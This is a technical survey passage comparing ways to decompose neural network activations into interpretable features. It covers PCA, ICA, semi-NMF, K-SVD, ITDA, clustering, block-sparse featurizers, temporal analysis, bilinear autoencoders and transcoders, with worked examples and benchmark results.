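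In some networks, combinations of neurons also seem to be better units than individual neurons. Principal component analysis, a method from the early twentieth century, finds the directions along which activations vary most. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in the image classifier AlexNet, these directions gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons did. The comparison might come out differently in a modern network, because AlexNet dates from 2012 and Cammarata's results suggest that later architectures may have made neurons easier to read.

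## Classical factorisation and clustering of activations

Researchers decomposed activations with standard statistical methods long before they trained SAEs. Barez and colleagues recount that in 1991 Elman used principal component analysis to follow the internal state of a small recurrent network as it processed a sentence word by word. Some researchers, including Liu and Han (2026) in *ICA Lens*, argue that these older methods recover much of the same structure as SAEs with a small fraction of the compute. Liu and Han point out that the Gemma Scope SAEs took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

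Most of these methods approximate an activation x as a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c_k d_k

An SAE has the same form, with an encoder that computes the weights. The classical methods differ in how they restrict the weights and the vectors, and each restriction amounts to an assumption about how the network stores concepts.

### Variance and independence

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average activation and then finds the direction v along which the activations vary most:

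maximise (1/n) Σ (v · xᵢ)², with ‖v‖ = 1

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. For a given number of directions, no other choice reconstructs the data with a smaller squared error. But PCA recovers a network's features only if they lie at right angles to each other and differ in variance.

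Suppose two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, are each zero on 98% of tokens. On the rest they are equally often positive and negative, and each has variance 1. The network mixes them along two directions that are not at right angles:

x = s₁ (1, 0) + s₂ (0.6, 0.8)

PCA returns (0.89, 0.45), with variance 1.6, and (0.45, −0.89), with variance 0.4. These are the sum and the difference of the two true directions, scaled to length 1. The scores on the two components are 0.89 and 0.45 when only s₁ is active at strength 1, and 0.89 and −0.45 when only s₂ is active at strength 1. Both components are therefore polysemantic, even though the network stores the two concepts separately.

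Independent component analysis (ICA) continues from there. It divides each PCA score by its standard deviation, a step called whitening, which gives every direction a variance of 1. The sources now point along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are at right angles, so only a rotation is missing. Variance can't determine the rotation any more, but the shape of the distribution can. A mixture of independent quantities looks more like a Gaussian bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so ICA searches for the least Gaussian directions. The usual algorithm, FastICA, solves

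maximise Σⱼ [mean of G(wⱼ · z) − g₀]², with the wⱼ at right angles and of length 1

where z is the whitened activation, G(t) = log cosh t, and g₀ is the mean of G for a Gaussian.

Excess kurtosis is a simpler measure of the same property. It is zero for a Gaussian and large for a quantity that is usually near zero but occasionally far from it. In the example, it is 47 along each source and 23.5 along each PCA direction, which is the lowest value in the plane. ICA therefore picks the source directions, and undoing the whitening recovers (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). To read s₁ from an activation, ICA takes the activation's dot product with (1, −0.75). This vector is orthogonal to (0.6, 0.8), so s₂ doesn't interfere.

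If the sources were Gaussian, excess kurtosis would be zero in every direction, so ICA could not identify them. Sources that tend to occur together, such as "pig" and "mammal", violate the assumption of independence, and ICA may then return mixtures of them.

### Making ICA work on language models

Earlier comparisons found ICA weaker than SAEs. Liu and Han argue that these comparisons used a standard implementation that works poorly on language-model activations. They fitted ICA to the embeddings and every residual-stream layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million activations per residual-stream layer. They also changed the procedure in three ways.

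Liu and Han scaled every activation to length 1 before whitening, because a few tokens have very large activations that would otherwise dominate the fit. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the number of layers that converged from 2 to 8 out of 12. Standard FastICA also fails on a whole layer if a single component doesn't converge. Liu and Han instead accepted a layer once 95% of its components had converged and flagged the rest as unstable, which raised the number of accepted layers to 10. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again.

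The ICA directions had much higher excess kurtosis than random ones, as expected, because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The decoder directions of public SAEs also scored well above random, which is more informative because SAE training doesn't directly reward high kurtosis. SAEs and ICA therefore seem to respond to some of the same structure.

To test whether people could understand the components, Liu and Han randomly sampled 50 stable ones from each model. Expert annotators studied the passages that activated each component most strongly, proposed a label, and wrote sentences to check it. A GPT-2 component labelled "after" scored −22.7 on "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" and only 1.5 when "through" replaced it. The sign is arbitrary in ICA, so the annotators labelled the side with the strongest example. Another component responded to advice about when to fight in a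 video game, but not to a sentence of the same form about leaving before dinner.

The annotators labelled 142 of the 150 components and were highly confident in 127 of the labels. A second expert tested those 127 labels with new pairs of sentences and found 121 supported, 6 partly supported and none wrong. The test was demanding, although the second expert had seen the labels before designing it. The audit also covered only ICA components, so it does not show how SAE latents or random directions would have fared.

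About two thirds of the components responded to a word, a short phrase or a surface form such as a first letter. Liu and Han measured how much preceding text a component needs before it responds, and found that components with higher kurtosis generally need less (correlations from −0.41 to −0.50). This helps explain why the components were so easy to label, since a pattern of one or two tokens is easy to spot. It also suggests that ICA's objective favours local patterns over the broad context that an investigator may care about more.

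### Probing, interventions and overlap with SAEs

Liu and Han then ran two tests from SAEBench. Sparse probing picks the few features that best separate one class of text from others, such as world news from sports and business, and trains a classifier on those features alone. A method does well if it concentrates the relevant information in a few features. Averaged over eight datasets and two layers per model, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat SAEs with smaller dictionaries, so having fewer features to choose from does not fully explain its success.

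The other test measures how selective an intervention is by deleting the features most associated with one class and comparing the damage to that class's classifier with the damage to the others. ICA did better than the SAEs when the test deleted a small or medium number of features, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the number was large. Part of ICA's advantage may come from having fewer components, because deleting ten of about 2,000 removes a larger share of the code than deleting ten of 16,000 SAE latents. However, that would not explain why the damage to other classes stayed fairly small. Liu and Han warn against relying on this test alone, because its results can depend on the benchmark's settings.

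If ICA and SAEs find the same features, each ICA direction should have a close match in the SAE dictionary. Most of the audited components had only a moderate match, with a median cosine similarity to the nearest SAE direction of between 0.42 and 0.44 in all three models. A random direction would reach only about 0.1 to 0.2 if the dictionary's directions were evenly spread, so the overlap is greater than chance. But Paulo and Belrose required 0.7 to count two SAE latents as the same, and the best match in the Qwen sample was 0.68.

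An ICA component and an SAE latent can behave similarly even when their cosine similarity is moderate. The "after" component has a similarity of 0.44 to its nearest SAE latent, which was the most active latent in the dictionary on the component's strongest example. For the components with the weakest matches, at 0.08 to 0.10, the nearest SAE latents were inactive on the components' strongest examples. The two methods also differ in how long their features stay active. In a sentence about a bank, SAE latents mostly peaked on single tokens, while an ICA component for finance stayed active through "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

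### Features built from groups of neurons

PCA and ICA allow positive and negative weights, so one component can cancel part of another. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) rules this out. It collects n activations as the columns of a matrix A and solves

minimise ‖A − ZY‖², with every entry of Z and Y at least 0

The columns of Z are the features, and Y records how much of each feature every activation contains. Since the features cannot cancel each other out, they tend to be parts that add up to a whole. *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018) applied NMF to image classifiers, whose ReLU activations are never negative, as NMF requires. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) used it to simplify a chess-playing network's activations without first choosing concepts to look for.

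The assumption fails in most current language models, whose gated neurons can take negative values. No sum of non-negative parts can reproduce a negative entry. Semi-NMF therefore keeps the restriction on Y but lets Z contain either sign. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, applied it to the hidden activations of MLPs, so that each feature is a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Their algorithm alternates between two steps. With Y fixed, it computes the best Z directly:

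Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. With Z fixed, it multiplies each entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error and can't make the entry negative. During training it also keeps only the largest 1% of the entries in each feature, which leaves about 143 neurons in a layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

A factorisation like this need not be unique, because different pairs of Z and Y can fit the data equally well. Shafran and colleagues tried three ways of choosing the starting values and got similar scores, which shows that the quality is stable but not that the features were the same each time.

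The clearest example is the days of the week in GPT-2 Large. The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the shared core raised the model's scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to one day raised that day's score by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered nearly all the others. Feature splitting in SAEs may therefore follow a real hierarchy, in which the network builds specific concepts by adding neurons to a general group.

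Shafran and colleagues also compared their features with SAE latents on two tasks. For detection, a language model described each feature and wrote sentences that should and should not activate it. Semi-NMF did about as well as or better than public SAEs trained on MLP outputs. For steering, the researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and another language model rated how well the text expressed the concept and how fluent it was. Semi-NMF beat the SAEs in every layer tested and often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about a concept.

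The experiments were very small. Most of the features came from 200 sentences that a language model had written about 20 concepts, and no comparison used more than 400 features. Semi-NMF had to cover only those sentences, not text of every kind as the public SAEs did. Semi-NMF also beat SAEs that Shafran and colleagues trained on the same sentences, but they report that SAE training was unstable with so little data. The steering result is good evidence that groups of neurons can control what a model writes, but it remains open whether semi-NMF would still find clean groups among the thousands of concepts in ordinary text.

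### Sparse dictionaries without an encoder

K-SVD, from 2006, is another way to learn a sparse dictionary D:

minimise ‖X − DC‖², with at most k non-zero entries in each column of C

The columns of X are activations, and the columns of C are their codes. The algorithm first holds the dictionary fixed and finds a sparse code for each activation. Then it updates the dictionary entries one at a time. For each entry, it takes the activations that use it, subtracts the other entries' contributions, and replaces the entry with the single direction that best fits the remainder.

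A version of K-SVD, a classical method, can learn a dictionary as large as a typical SAE's, although *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had dismissed K-SVD and similar methods as impractical for large language models. *DB-KSVD* (2025) ran this version on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 2.6 million activations and one machine with 128 parallel workers. It learned as many as 16,384 dictionary entries in 2,304 dimensions.

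The difficult step is finding the sparse code. DB-KSVD uses matching pursuit, which picks the dictionary entry with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on the remainder. This works well when the entries are close to perpendicular. In the ICA example, setting both sources to strength 1 gives x = (1.6, 0.8), which has the same dot product with both directions. If matching pursuit starts with (1, 0), it assigns that direction a strength of 1.6 and then gives (0.6, 0.8) only 0.64. Refitting both strengths at the end would correct this. A worse error occurs if the dictionary also contains the sum of the two directions, scaled to length 1. Matching pursuit then chooses only that entry, and two separate concepts look like one.

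Inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA) skips dictionary learning almost entirely and builds its dictionary from activations the model has actually produced (Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed, 2025). It goes through a set of texts and tries to rebuild each activation x from the current dictionary with matching pursuit. If the error ‖x − x̂‖² exceeds a threshold, it scales x to length 1 and adds it to the dictionary. A lower threshold gives a larger dictionary and better reconstruction. The method assumes that some activations represent individual concepts well, but a real activation usually combines several concepts, and ITDA stores the combination as a single entry.

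Leask and colleagues built their dictionaries with about 1% of the time and data that an SAE needs. For GPT-2 Small, a dictionary took 8 minutes on average, compared with 2 to 8 hours for an SAE. They also built dictionaries for the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on a consumer graphics card. At the time, the largest model with public SAEs had 27 billion parameters.

Each entry also comes with a ready-made label, the text and token that produced it. In the 70-billion-parameter model, an entry taken from the word "surprising" responds to expressions of surprise. But these labels can mislead. An entry taken from the word "a" responds to offers of help with homework, which was the subject of the passage.

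Since the labels refer to text rather than to directions, researchers can compare the dictionaries of different models directly by counting the entries they share, which they cannot do with SAEs. Leask and colleagues used this method to match layers between copies of GPT-2 trained from different starting weights. They identified the corresponding layer 88% of the time for GPT-2 small and 89% for GPT-2 medium, compared with 69% and 61% using a standard similarity measure.

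On two Pythia models, ITDA generally reconstructed activations better than the original ReLU SAEs but worse than TopK SAEs, and on Gemma 2 2B it did much worse than SAEs. It also did worse than ICA in Liu and Han's sparse probing. Leask and colleagues don't recommend ITDA where good SAEs already exist, but suggest it for very large models or for studies that need a dictionary for every checkpoint.

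### One concept for each activation

Clustering is the extreme case of a sparse code, since it describes each activation with a single entry. K-means, the standard method, chooses K centres μ₁, …, μ_K to solve

minimise Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

where c(i) is the centre nearest to xᵢ. This suits data in which each activation belongs to one kind. If ten concepts can each be present or absent independently, there are 1,024 combinations, and K-means may need a separate cluster for each. It has no way to represent that two of the clusters share nine concepts.

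Vector quantisation also assigns each activation to its nearest entry in a list, called a codebook, but it learns the codebook together with an encoder and a decoder. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, used it to find concepts in the last layer of four language models. (Other work quantises the changes between layers instead.) If z is the encoder's output for activation h, e is the nearest codebook entry and ĥ is the decoder's reconstruction, the loss is

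‖h − ĥ‖² + 0.25 ‖z − e‖²

The second term keeps the encoder's outputs close to the codebook. Each codebook entry moves gradually towards the average of the outputs assigned to it, and a restart rule brings unused entries back into use.

Yu and colleagues tested the concepts on film reviews, toxic comments and news topics. They removed a concept's direction from the activation that determines the model's answer and measured how much the model's confidence changed. Their method produced the largest change in six of the nine results for three of the models, ahead of K-means and hierarchical clustering, which merges similar activations step by step. The advantage was clear for Llama 2 on toxic comments, where the change was 0.123, against 0.050 for K-means, but many of the other differences were tiny.

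Vector quantisation also used far less memory. With 500,000 activations it needed 2.5 gigabytes, compared with 17.5 for K-means. Hierarchical clustering used 229 gigabytes with only 200,000 activations. However, vector quantisation and K-means had similar running times, and a version of K-means that processes the data in small batches would need much less memory.

In the same test with SAEs, on film reviews, removing the learned concept changed a Qwen model's confidence by 0.296, while removing the concept built from the strongest SAE latent changed it by 0.058. But the test used only one latent, and an SAE spreads its description of an activation over many. The codebook had also been trained on text from the task, while the SAE was general-purpose. Yu and colleagues therefore treat SAEs as a complement to the codebook rather than a competitor. One concept per activation may be enough for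 a classification task with a few broad topics, but it leaves out most of the content of a sentence in which topic, grammar and tone all matter.

### How many features each method can find

| Method | Most features possible | Features used for one activation | Largest number tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA and ICA | One per dimension | Nearly all | 2,304 (ICA) |
| Semi-NMF | No fixed limit | Any number | 500 |
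| K-SVD | No fixed limit | A chosen maximum, 20 to 80 | 16,384 |
| ITDA | No fixed limit | A chosen maximum, such as 40 | 17,939 |
| Clustering and vector quantisation | No fixed limit | One | About 400 |

The limit on the number of components matters most for ICA, which has the best evidence of the group. If superposition is right, a layer with 2,304 dimensions stores many more than 2,304 features, and ICA must miss most of them or return mixtures. For example, if three independent sources of equal strength and frequency lie along the three arrows at 120 degrees used earlier to illustrate superposition, excess kurtosis is the same in every direction of the plane. ICA therefore cannot use excess kurtosis to identify the true directions.

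ICA also describes activations less compactly than an SAE does. Almost every component has a non-zero score on every token, so a researcher who reads only the strongest few misses part of the activation. With one component per dimension, ICA can rebuild the normalised activation exactly, but so can any other complete set of directions.

Liu and Han accept that ICA can't find more components than the activations have dimensions, and present it as a "first lens" rather than a replacement for SAEs. They argue that much early work doesn't need a complete dictionary, because a few thousand readable directions, found with little compute for every layer, can show which layers are worth training an SAE on. The human audit and the probing results support that use fairly strongly, but they don't help someone looking for a rare feature that ICA has no room for. As a next step, Liu and Han propose overcomplete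 ICA, which allows more components than dimensions. It would need a different procedure, because whitening makes the sources orthogonal, and a space can't have more orthogonal directions than dimensions.

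## Features with more than one dimension

SAEs, ICA and K-SVD all treat a concept as a single direction, along which only the strength can vary. Some researchers argue that this is the wrong unit, because many concepts vary in several ways at once. For example, language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which places each day next to the days before and after it. On a line, the two days at the ends would each be missing a neighbour. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) cites this common example from earlier work.

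### How an SAE divides a circle

The seven days of the week could lie on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). An SAE could cover this plane with four latents, pointing along the two axes and their opposites. Tuesday would need two active latents, with an L1 penalty of 0.62 + 0.78 = 1.40. A dictionary with one latent per day would need only one, with a penalty of 1. Both dictionaries reconstruct Tuesday exactly, so SAE training favours the seven separate latents for their lower penalty. The resulting code doesn't show that the seven belong together or that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday.

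A continuous quantity, such as the angle of a line in an image, doesn't divide naturally into a particular number of pieces. If eight evenly spaced latents represent a circle, with one active at a time, the largest squared error is 15% of the squared radius. With sixteen latents, it is 4%. The number of pieces therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, which may explain some feature splitting.

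Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, call this tiling and describe two forms of it. In shattering, different parts of the curve activate almost entirely different latents. In dilution, the same latents are active along much of the curve, but there are too many of them to form a compact group. On artificial data, SAEs did represent curved features with compact groups of latents, but did so best when about four latents were active. Even where the SAEs failed to do this, Bhalla and colleagues could recover the shapes by analysing the codes, so the SAEs keep much of the information about the curve, but someone has to work out which latents to combine.

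### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, proposed a method that learns the groups during training. They assume that an activation is a sum of a few points, each from a region that belongs to one concept:

x = m₁ + m₂ + … + noise

Each region can be curved, but it must fit inside a b-dimensional subspace, where b is much smaller than the width of the activation. A circle needs b = 2 and a helix needs b = 3, even though one number is enough to specify a position on either.

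A block-sparse featurizer divides its code into G blocks of b numbers. In one version, each block g has a matrix D_g whose b rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. Leaving out a scaling constant, the featurizer computes

z_g = D_g x

for every block, keeps the k blocks with the largest norms ‖z_g‖, and sets the others to zero. It then adds up what the remaining blocks contribute:

x̂ = Σ D_gᵀ z_g

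Take x = (1.2, 1.6, 0.3, −0.4), and suppose the first block covers the first two coordinates and the second block covers the last two. The codes are

z₁ = (1.2, 1.6), with norm 2.0

z₂ = (0.3, −0.4), with norm 0.5

If k = 1, the featurizer keeps only the first block and returns (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0), with a squared error of 0.25. If the first block represents the circle of weekdays, its norm of 2 is the strength with which a weekday is present, and its angle of 53 degrees indicates Tuesday, which lies at 51 degrees.

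If b = 1, each block is a single number and its norm is its absolute value, so the method is a TopK SAE whose latents can be negative. With larger blocks, the individual numbers in a block have no fixed meaning, because rotating the directions inside the block changes the numbers but not the norm or the reconstruction. Fel and colleagues therefore apply PCA to each block's contributions and interpret the resulting axes.

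The other two versions learn a separate encoder. One of them also replaces the fixed k with a threshold θ, which shortens every block's code by θ and removes blocks shorter than θ. With θ = 0.6, the second block in the example disappears and the first shrinks to (0.84, 1.12), which has length 1.4 and the same angle.

### Results on vision models

Fel and colleagues first tested the method on artificial activations. They placed 128 features in 128 dimensions, half straight lines and half curved shapes, and added four at a time. They matched each feature to one block and measured how much of the feature's variance that block reconstructed. The method's three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the best possible score of 0.99. A TopK SAE scored 0.53, even though it could use as many latents for each feature as the feature had dimensions. But the artificial data follow the method's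 assumption exactly, so the result doesn't show that real networks follow it too.

For a real network, the researchers used DINOv3, a vision model trained on unlabeled images. Larger blocks always reconstructed its activations better, so they could not use reconstruction to choose the best size. Instead, they counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a fixed accuracy. Blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions, shorter than an SAE's at every dictionary size and sparsity they tried. Much of the reduction comes from using fewer bits to specify which parts are active. Specifying 8 of 4,096 three-dimensional blocks takes about 81 bits, while specifying 24 of 12,288 separate latents takes about 247.

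Blocks given 16 dimensions used only about three on average. Fel, Kowal and Byun suggest in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that this is because images are projections of a three-dimensional world. But a block can also use several dimensions by combining unrelated features. On artificial data, Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that held as many as three separate straight-line features. The average therefore does not show how many dimensions a typical visual concept has.

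The best evidence for a curved feature comes from InceptionV1. In 2020 Cammarata and others found neurons in this network that each respond to curves at a particular angle, and later work used SAE latents to fill the gaps between those angles. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers every angle, which means that neurons that look like good features on their own are fragments of a larger one. As a curve turns through a full circle, 59% of the variation in the block's contribution follows one cycle per turn, 18% follows two and 12% follows three. The two-cycle part is the same after a curve turns by 180 degrees, which explains why some curve neurons respond to both orientations. When the block's input contained only the one-cycle part and noise, the other two parts fell to about 0.04% each.

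Other results are less decisive. In DINOv3, a search for blocks that tracked lighting in images of twelve computer-generated objects found one for brightness and another for shadow, whatever the object was. Blocks also detected image classes better than SAE latents did, but that test used labelled images to fit the best direction inside each block, which can't be done for a latent with only one number. In SDXL, an image generator, moving within a block produced different kinds of pretzel, hat or coffee cup.

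### When a feature splits across blocks

Jerpelea and Ananthram ran a similar artificial test and found a smaller advantage for blocks. Their block-sparse featurizer scored 0.77, compared with 0.36 for an SAE of equal size. Grouping the SAE's latents after training raised its score to 0.65. When some features tended to occur together, the grouped SAE's score fell to 0.59, while the block-sparse featurizer's stayed at 0.77. Blocks therefore help most when concepts are correlated, as they often are in real data, because grouping latents by when they are active can then merge separate concepts.

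Blocks do not remove the splitting problem, however. In ten runs that differed only in the random seed, many curved features were sometimes split across two blocks. Every feature fitted in a single block in at least one run, so one block was enough to capture any of them. Changing the number of blocks did not help, and keeping more blocks active made the splitting worse. The two blocks usually covered nearly perpendicular parts of the feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram suggest that both blocks start to learn the feature early in training and then each specialises in what the other misses, but say they do not fully understand the cause.

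The proposed remedy, Tournament Top-K, goes through the blocks from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps too much with one it has already chosen. If two blocks become very similar, the one that has won more of these contests permanently excludes the other. The method raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90% on the correlated data.

They also tried mixing blocks of one, two and three dimensions, so that each feature could use a block of the right size. All four selection rules failed. Under the ordinary rule, larger blocks tended to have larger norms, so even straight-line features usually ended up in three-dimensional blocks. Dividing each norm by the square root of the block's size favored one-dimensional blocks too much. A correct assignment would have had a lower loss, but training did not reach it because moving a feature to another block initially makes the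 reconstruction worse.

Finally, they extended blocks to crosscoders, which here use one code for the activations of two models. A block can store a feature of one model in some of its dimensions and an unrelated feature of the other model in the rest. Reserving some blocks for each model made this much rarer. In a crosscoder for DINOv3 and CLIP (a model trained on images and captions), they found matches for 82% of the blocks from a featurizer trained on DINOv3 alone, but only 53% of the blocks from one trained on CLIP alone. In these real models, most features were still split among several blocks, and they had to ablate quite a few blocks at once to see an effect.

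### Steering robots

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) compares blocks with SAEs in robot models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The SAEs are a fair baseline because they use the same training data and procedure, with a block size of one. The researchers told a robot to reach for one object and edited the model's features to send it to another. They edited the model's representations of the object's name, the image or the target position, and compared each edit with replacing the whole activation.

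| Where the edit was made | Blocks edited | Numbers in those blocks | Effect with blocks | SAE latents edited | Effect with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word for the object | 2.2 | 6.5 | 83.8% | 3.5 | 81.9% |
| Image | 20.4 | 61.2 | 84.6% | 36.3 | 97.3% |
| Target position | 1.0 | 3.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98.2% |

Each block has three dimensions, so although editing with blocks involved fewer features, it changed more numbers than editing with the SAE in all three cases. The SAE also worked better on images. Blocks had their clearest advantage in trials with a real robot, where the researchers edited only the word. The robot put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and in 45 of 60 with the SAE.

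They also found a block that is active when a robot recovers from a failed grasp, and used it to find similar moments in the training data. When they excluded those moments (1.4% of the tokens) from the training loss, the robot's mean delay in reopening its gripper after the researchers had closed it too early rose from 3.1 to 12.9 seconds. The robot still completed all 20 ordinary trials. This is a useful way to find training data, but the comparison did not include an SAE, so it doesn't show that the method needs blocks.

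### Concepts that last for many tokens

Fel and colleagues suspect that applying blocks directly to language would be a mistake, because text has a structure over time that blocks ignore. SAEs ignore it too, as Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show from the SAE's loss. The loss adds a separate sparsity penalty R for each token. Minimising it is equivalent to finding the most probable codes under the assumption

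P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

where z_t is the code for token t. Multiplying the terms means treating the codes as independent, as if the concepts at one word gave no information about those at the next. It also means expecting the same number of active latents throughout a text.

Neither assumption fits language models well. Lubana and colleagues found that activations have more dimensions later in a text, and that directions taken from up to 100 preceding tokens account for as much as 80% of an activation's variance. An SAE latent can stay active for a whole sentence, but the training objective does not favor this.

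Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into two perpendicular parts:

x_t = predictable part + new part

An attention layer builds the predictable part of the current activation from earlier ones, using the current activation to decide how to combine them. An ordinary SAE encoder then describes what remains, and the sparsity penalty applies only to this new part. If the earlier activations all point along (1, 0) and the current one is (3, 1), the predictable part is (3, 0), and the sparse code only has to describe the new part, (0, 1).

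Lubana and colleagues trained this model and several SAEs on a billion tokens of activations from Gemma 2 2B. It reconstructed the activations about as well as the best SAE, explaining 73% to 79% of the variance. They then compared what the codes represented:

- **Stories.** In 50 stories with clear events, the predictable codes were much more similar within an event than between events. SAE codes showed little of this structure and mostly grouped tokens by word.
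- **Misleading sentences.** In "The old man the boat", "man" is a verb. The predictable codes grouped the words according to the correct reading, while the SAE codes followed the misleading one.
- **Conversations.** The predictable codes separated the user's words from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through each conversation. SAE codes jumped from token to token.

These results show that the predictable part contains information about context that is hard to find in SAE codes. They provide less evidence about whether a person can break that part into concepts, because it has no sparsity penalty and the researchers mostly studied it through similarity maps and projections. The features they labelled individually came from the new part. Evidence that the model uses the predictable part is also limited. In a task where the model had to learn a network of nine words from the prompt,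 editing this part changed its predictions as expected for four of the nine, while editing the other codes did not work at all.

### Features made from squares

Bilinear autoencoders allow curved features without fixing the size of a block. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, replaced the SAE's usual latent with a product of two dot products, (l · x)(r · x). Combining several such products gives a latent of the form

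z = Σⱼ λⱼ (vⱼ · x)²

where the vⱼ are perpendicular directions and the weights λⱼ can be positive or negative. For the weekdays, take v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (0, 1) and both weights equal to 1. Monday gives 1² + 0² = 1 and Tuesday gives 0.62² + 0.78² ≈ 1, so one latent detects all seven days equally. To find which day it is, one projects the activation onto v₁ and v₂.

The decoder reconstructs the products of every pair of entries in the activation x, rather than x itself. Researchers can therefore work out a latent's shape from its weights, without running any text through the model. But x and −x have the same products, so the method can't distinguish them.

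Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, applied the method to Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a small language model. Latents that could combine several directions reconstructed activations better than latents with one direction. One latent responds to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". When the researchers limited how many directions the latents could combine, five dimensions captured most of them well, but without the limit, most latents used nearly every available dimension. The low dimension is therefore partly a result of the limit, not just a property of the language model. The method also has a familiar instability, in that autoencoders with different sparsity penalties agreed on only 15% to 50% of individual latents, although those with similar penalties covered more than 90% of the same space. The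 researchers leave ablation and steering to future work.

### Choosing and understanding a subspace

Researchers also have to choose a block size, and the evidence for any particular value is weak. Fel and colleagues found that description length changes little near its minimum and that the best size falls as the dictionary grows. They are more confident that blocks help than that any exact size is best. In the robot models, 16-dimensional blocks used about five dimensions rather than three. One size is also unlikely to suit every concept, but training with mixed sizes has not worked so far.

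It is also unclear whether a three-dimensional block is easier to understand than three latents. A block is easier if its dimensions are aspects of one thing, such as the angle of a curve, because one label replaces a long list of latents for different angles. But a full explanation has to cover both when the block is active and what each position in it means. Fel and colleagues say that nearby images in their grids for the SDXL blocks are similar, but that the axes have no clear meaning. Much of the evidence that blocks are interpretable consists of coloured point clouds and selected examples. A stronger test would measure how well people or language models can predict the positions of new inputs in a block from a written description of it, and compare this with predictions made from descriptions of SAE latents.

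Most of the strong evidence for blocks comes from images and robots, where angles, positions and lighting vary continuously. The main language results here come from two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 0.8B, and from methods other than block-sparse featurizers. The weekday circle shows that a language model can have curved features, but many concepts that matter in an audit, such as deception or a hidden instruction, have no obvious circle or scale.

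## Transcoders and other decompositions of what a layer computes

SAEs, ICA and block-sparse featurizers describe a network's activations at one point, but they don't explain how the next layer transforms them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) illustrate this problem in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one sentence might show that this latent before an MLP activates another latent after it. But English surnames might activate the later latent too, and in other sentences the Polish surname latent might have no effect on it. To find out, a researcher would have to trace the signal through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity.

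On this view, an explanation has to cover the computation a layer performs as well as the activations it outputs. Some methods train a simpler function to replace the MLP, and others split the layer's weights into parts.

### From a layer's input to its output

An SAE trained on an MLP's output takes that output and rebuilds it. A transcoder takes the MLP's input x and predicts the output:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

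TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

A transcoder has the same equations as an SAE except for the target. For example, suppose a layer computes the absolute value of a single number. The inputs 2 and −2 both give 2, so an SAE on the output produces the same code for both. A transcoder can have one latent for ReLU(x) and another for ReLU(−x), so its code distinguishes the two inputs.

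Transcoders also make it easier to trace connections between layers. Let dᵢ be the decoder direction of a latent in one layer and eⱼ the encoder direction of a latent in a later layer. Since each layer only adds to the residual stream, the direct contribution of the earlier latent to the later one on the same token is

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The dot product of dᵢ and eⱼ depends only on the weights, while zᵢ depends on the input. If dᵢ = (0.6, 0.8) and eⱼ = (0.5, 1), the dot product is 1.1 for every text. The earlier latent then contributes 2.2 on a token where zᵢ is 2, and nothing where zᵢ is 0. Two SAE latents on either side of an MLP have no such fixed connection, because the MLP's response to a change depends on everything else in its input. When the signal passes through an attention head, the formula also includes a factor for how much one token attends to the other, which depends on the input.

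Researchers can use the fixed part to learn about a latent without running the model on any text. For one latent in the first layer of GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of its encoder direction with the embedding of every token. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the latent probably responds to Polish and similar surnames. But a large dot product between two latents does not guarantee that the connection matters, since the two may never be relevant to the same text.

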